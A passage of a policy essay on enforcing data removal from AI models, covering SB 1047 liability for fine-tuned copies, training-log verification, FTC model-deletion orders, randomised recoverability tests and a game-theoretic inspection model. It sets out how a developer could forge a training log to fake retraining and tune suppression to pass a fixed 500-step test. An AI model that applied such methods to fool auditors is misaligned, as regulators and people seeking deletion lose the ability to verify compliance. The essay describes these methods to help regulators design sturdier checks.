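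Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and explain how its tests assessed "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards. A developer therefore could not have relied on a filter that users can delete. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those penalties would have been up to $10 million and $30 million.

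But the bill had a gap for inexpensive fine-tuning, where suppression is weakest. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost $30 million, so the clause covered only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million. Undoing a model's safeguards usually costs a tiny fraction of $10 million. The state could have replied that the original model had still "materially enabled" the harm, and that the duty to test for modifications had no minimum cost. Still, McBarnet's creative compliers look for precise thresholds like this one.

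In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention liability for modified copies.

A more direct objection is that a developer that publishes weights can't watch or stop the people who alter them, so it may respond to liability by not publishing. That would be a real loss, because many of the experiments that exposed weak unlearning required researchers to download and alter a model. Much of the industry would also resist. In July 2026, Masnick reported in Techdirt that most of it was supporting an open letter, organised by Nvidia, against limits on open-weight models. SB 1047 reduced the deterrent to publishing by requiring reasonable care instead of a guarantee, and by excluding harm from information that an ordinary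 person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Reasonable care has its own weakness, though. The bill's factors included how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If every large developer relies on refusal training, refusal training starts to look reasonable. European carmakers may have felt safe for a similar reason.

Members of Congress have since revived the idea of liability. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senate negotiators have discussed a general duty of care, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. How much either proposal encouraged removal would depend largely on whether courts treated a stranger's fine-tuning as foreseeable. Developers would find it hard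 to argue that it was unforeseeable after so many published experiments.

### Rules about training data, and how to prove compliance

A rule about training data applies before training, when removal is easiest. China's standard already contains one, and the draft European guidelines on web scraping move in the same direction. Such a rule doesn't affect models that already exist, and a developer may miss the forum post that misspells Verrin's name. A regulator could measure how often a developer's filter misses records by hiding some known ones in a sample of data and counting how many it catches. Establishing what the developer actually trained on is much harder.

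Suppose that the developer says it has retrained without the three pages, and gives the regulator the new weights as proof. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that weights can't prove this, because different data can produce the same weights. At each step of training, the program takes a small batch of b examples and moves the weights by the average of the changes they call for:

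w_next = w − η × (1/b) × Σ ∇L(w, xᵢ)

Here w is the current weights, η sets the size of the step, and ∇L(w, xᵢ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on example xᵢ rises fastest. The examples affect the weights only through the average of their gradients. Two different batches with the same average gradient therefore produce the same new weights, just as 2 and 8 have the same average as 4 and 6.

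A training log doesn't solve the problem. The regulator could demand a record of every batch and the weights that followed, then rerun some steps to check them. But a dishonest developer that had never retrained could forge the log of the original training run:

1. It finds every step whose batch included one of the three pages.
2. For each of those steps, it searches the rest of its data for a batch without the page that gives nearly the same average.
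3. It writes the substitute batch into the log.

The steps now pass the check, the log contains no trace of the pages, and the developer hasn't changed the model. Thudi and colleagues showed this was feasible for standard research models. The substitutes only have to match within a small error, which a regulator must tolerate anyway because different hardware gives slightly different results. A log that the developer wrote alone is therefore weak evidence, even though nobody has shown that a developer could forge the whole log of a large language model this way. A regulator that could rerun the training more exactly would also be harder to fool.

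Thudi and colleagues concluded that a developer can show, under outside scrutiny, that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm, but not that the resulting weights are free of the deleted data's influence. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) describe a system that gives the user a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed unlearning procedure and that the user's record is not in the new training set. They tested it on regression models and neural networks, not on anything close to a commercial chatbot. The proof also wouldn't reveal a near-duplicate of the record, spelled differently, that remained in the training set.

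Another approach lets users test for deletion themselves. A user plants a distinctive marker in their own data, so that a model trained on the data reacts to the marker. After requesting deletion, the user checks whether the reaction has gone. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) notes that such checks succeed only with some probability and cover only the marked data. Verrin couldn't use them because he didn't write the three pages. *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (2024) presents ways for a dishonest developer to pass the main kinds of check while keeping what the model learned from the data.

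These results undermine rules about where a model's weights came from much more than they undermine rules about what people can get out of the model. If a chatbot calls Verrin a fraudster after fine-tuning on unrelated text, the regulator can count how often it does so, regardless of what is in the log.

### Deleting the whole model

Regulators have less to prove if they order a company to delete the whole model. They have to show that the company obtained or used the data unlawfully, but not which weights hold it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required deletion in several settlements. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. The FTC had alleged that the company misled people about facial recognition and kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. The following year WW International,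 formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete facial recognition models and the images used to develop them.

American copyright law offers a similar remedy. After a successful case, a judge may order the destruction of infringing copies and of "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles that someone could use to reproduce them. A model that can reproduce a novel might fit that description even if a court decided that the model wasn't a copy. But the judge doesn't have to order destruction, and the Bartz settlement didn't require Anthropic to destroy its models.

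Deletion changes the incentive because the penalty grows with the value of the model. In the small cost model, P becomes the cost of retraining plus the sales lost in the meantime. A filter can reduce a fine for bad outputs but not this penalty, because here the company is at fault for how it got the data. So the company has a strong reason to check its data before training.

The remedy may be too severe for anyone to use. A facial recognition model built on one company's photos is closely connected to the wrongdoing, but a general chatbot may have gained almost nothing from Verrin's three pages, and millions of people may depend on it. If developers expect judges to refuse such orders, the threat won't affect their decisions. The threat could even discourage them from keeping good records of where their data came from, because the records might cause them to lose the model.

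Cooper and colleagues mention unlearning as a finer-grained alternative to deletion, and Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, propose ways to build it into the enforcement of privacy law. But with current methods, an order to unlearn would often be an order to suppress. A delayed deletion order would be more useful. It would require the company to leave the material out of its next training run, retire the old model by a fixed date, and use a filter until then. A company that replaces its models every year or so could afford to comply with a delayed order, and would therefore find it believable. The order would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

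### Testing what people can recover

A recoverability test makes suppression harder to pass off as removal. The regulator takes a copy of the model, uses a stated amount of effort to try to recover the material, and measures how much comes back. European regulators already ask how easily someone could extract personal data from a model, but they don't specify how much effort to test with. Cooper and colleagues expect judges and officials who assess suppression to ask, similarly, whether the developer made a reasonable effort given how hard the information is to extract.

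The budget should depend on who can access the model. For a chatbot on a company's servers, the regulator could test with prompts and the fine-tuning service that customers use. For published weights, it should assume any attack that a motivated person could afford.

The test must also match the rule's purpose. In Verrin's case, the regulator should fine-tune the model on text that doesn't mention the supposed fraud, then check that his record returns no more often than it would in a model that never saw the three pages. For weapons, the regulator should measure the total effort needed to obtain the ability by any route, including teaching it again from scratch. Filtering combined with suppression might do much better on that test than filtering alone, as in *DETER*, and a rule that credited only removal would then encourage the weaker protection.

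In Verrin's case, the regulator would need to compare the model with one trained without the pages, and if the developer could easily afford to train that model, it could have offered it to the public instead. A cheaper control is to ask the same fine-tuned model about invented people with similar jobs and home towns. If it accuses Verrin far more often than it accuses them, it very probably kept something about him. The control isn't perfect, because an accurate page about a fraud trial at which Verrin was a witness could also lead the model to accuse him more often.

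Developers can game a recoverability test, like a laboratory emissions test, if they know exactly what it involves. Suppose a regulation specifies 500 steps of fine-tuning on a published set of texts, after which the record may appear in at most 5 of 100 answers. A developer can simulate that procedure during training and adjust the model until it passes. The record might then appear in 4 answers after 500 steps and in 60 after 600. The developer would have designed the suppression to last the specified 500 steps, much as British companies designed subsidiaries in which they owned exactly half the shares.

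A test can be too narrow in the kind of attack it uses as well as in the number of steps. Unlearning that survives compression may still fail under light fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's test could miss facts that a developer hid separately.

The regulator can make the test harder to game by drawing the budget at random. If every number of steps from 100 to 5,000 is equally likely, the model that gives way at 600 steps will fail about 90% of the time. The regulator can also choose the texts and the type of attack after the developer has submitted the model. A developer that really removed the record has little to prepare for, even if it may complain about not seeing the test in advance. Its model should treat Verrin much like a stranger after any number of steps on text that doesn't mention the fraud.

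### How often to inspect

Such tests cost money, so the regulator can't run them on every model after every complaint. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) used game theory to work out how many inspections are worthwhile. Their game is between an auditor and an AI operator that has received deletion requests.

The operator chooses how much of the data's influence to leave in the model, measured by a number ε. At ε = 0 the model is statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the data, and a larger ε means sloppier unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, which costs the operator K/ε, where K grows with the square of the share of data that people want deleted. The auditor chooses a number of inspections, m, each costing c. In the simplest version, the chance that at least one inspection catches the operator is

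D = 1 − e^(−mε).

More inspections raise this chance, and so does sloppier unlearning. If the auditor catches the operator, it imposes a fine p and makes the operator unlearn to a required standard, ε₀. The operator's expected cost is therefore

(1 − D) × K/ε + D × (p + K/ε₀).

The auditor wants fines to bring in more than inspections cost, and also dislikes a high ε. In the basic game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

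Lin and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither the auditor nor the operator would change alone. In it, the auditor always makes some inspections and the operator always leaves some influence behind. If the auditor never inspected, the operator would ignore every request, which would make inspections very profitable. If the operator unlearned almost perfectly, inspections would find nothing and the auditor would stop. When the operator leaves influence ε, the fine is p and each inspection costs c, the auditor's best number of inspections is ln(pε/c)/ε, or none if ε is at or below c/p. So the auditor may gain nothing from inspecting when tests are expensive and fines are small.

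The table solves these equations using settings from the paper's simulations, with a fine 20 times the cost of one inspection.

| Share of data to delete | Influence left (ε) | Inspections | Chance of catching the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 25% | 0.18 | 7.1 | 72% |

As requests increase, the operator unlearns less thoroughly because the damage to its model is greater. The auditor inspects more at first. Eventually the unlearning is sloppy enough that each inspection is more likely to expose it, so the auditor can make slightly fewer. Lin and colleagues call this a paradox, but with these settings the number of inspections falls only from about 7.4 to 7.1, and it never falls if the fine is below roughly 14 times the cost of an inspection. A regulator shouldn't treat this result as a reason to cut inspections when complaints rise.

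The game is more useful on fines and publicity. In the simulations, raising a very low fine improves compliance sharply, but each further increase helps less. Announcing the number of inspections in advance always leaves the auditor better off by its own measure, which combines revenue and compliance. An auditor that cares mostly about revenue will announce fewer inspections than it would otherwise have made, and compliance will get worse. One that cares enough about compliance will announce more, and compliance will improve, because the operator knows how many inspections to expect and responds to that number.

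The announcement matters even more if the auditor gains nothing from fines. In the basic game, the auditor can't influence an operator that has already chosen, so inspecting would only cost it money. It would stop inspecting, and the operator would ignore the requests. Real officials have other reasons to inspect, including the corrections that follow, which the auditor's payoff leaves out. But the result supports writing a minimum number of inspections into the law, so that a regulator short of money can't quietly abandon them. The regulator can publish that number and still keep the texts and attacks secret.

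Real agencies shouldn't rely on these numbers. Lin and colleagues based their model's accuracy losses on a program with 7,850 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They also assume that inspections are independent and use the best possible test, but real tests of the same AI model would tend to miss the same things. In their model, the auditor can fine even an operator that has met the required standard, because an inspection might detect any remaining influence. Nobody can yet calculate ε for a large language model.

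### Substance over form

A legislature could also try to ban gaming in general. It might write that a developer must not avoid a duty to remove material by making it harder to find. An official could then reject the model that passed at 500 steps but fails at 600. British regulators tried this kind of principle against creative accounting, and McBarnet had doubts about how well it worked.

After the orphan subsidiary, the Companies Act 1989 stopped relying on share counts and board seats. Broadly, a parent now had to include in its accounts any company in which it had a participating interest and over which it actually exercised control. Companies responded with the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two firms each took half of a new company, claimed that neither controlled it, and left it out of their accounts.

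Principles also tend to turn back into rules. A British accounting standard that told companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts. Companies demanded guidance, the standard-setters supplied detailed examples, and some companies treated the examples as new rules to work around. Judges had the same problem when they rejected a circular tax scheme and remarked that it had no business purpose and was finished by lunchtime. Later schemes took longer and recorded a business purpose in the minutes. If an AI regulator advised that a model would "normally" comply if it survived 500 steps, developers would soon build many models to survive 500 steps and no more.

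Enforcers may also be reluctant to use such broad powers, as the British review panel was. By 2001 it had used the substance principle only once, against a small company. A court defeat could have weakened the principle, and critics could fairly say that people should know in advance what the law requires. McBarnet saw some value in the uncertainty, since companies may be more careful if they can't tell where the boundary lies. But she warned that an unused power soon loses its deterrent effect.

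Randomised testing provides some of that useful uncertainty without making the duty vague. The developer knows that its model must not reveal Verrin's record more readily than a model that never had it, but doesn't know how the regulator will check.
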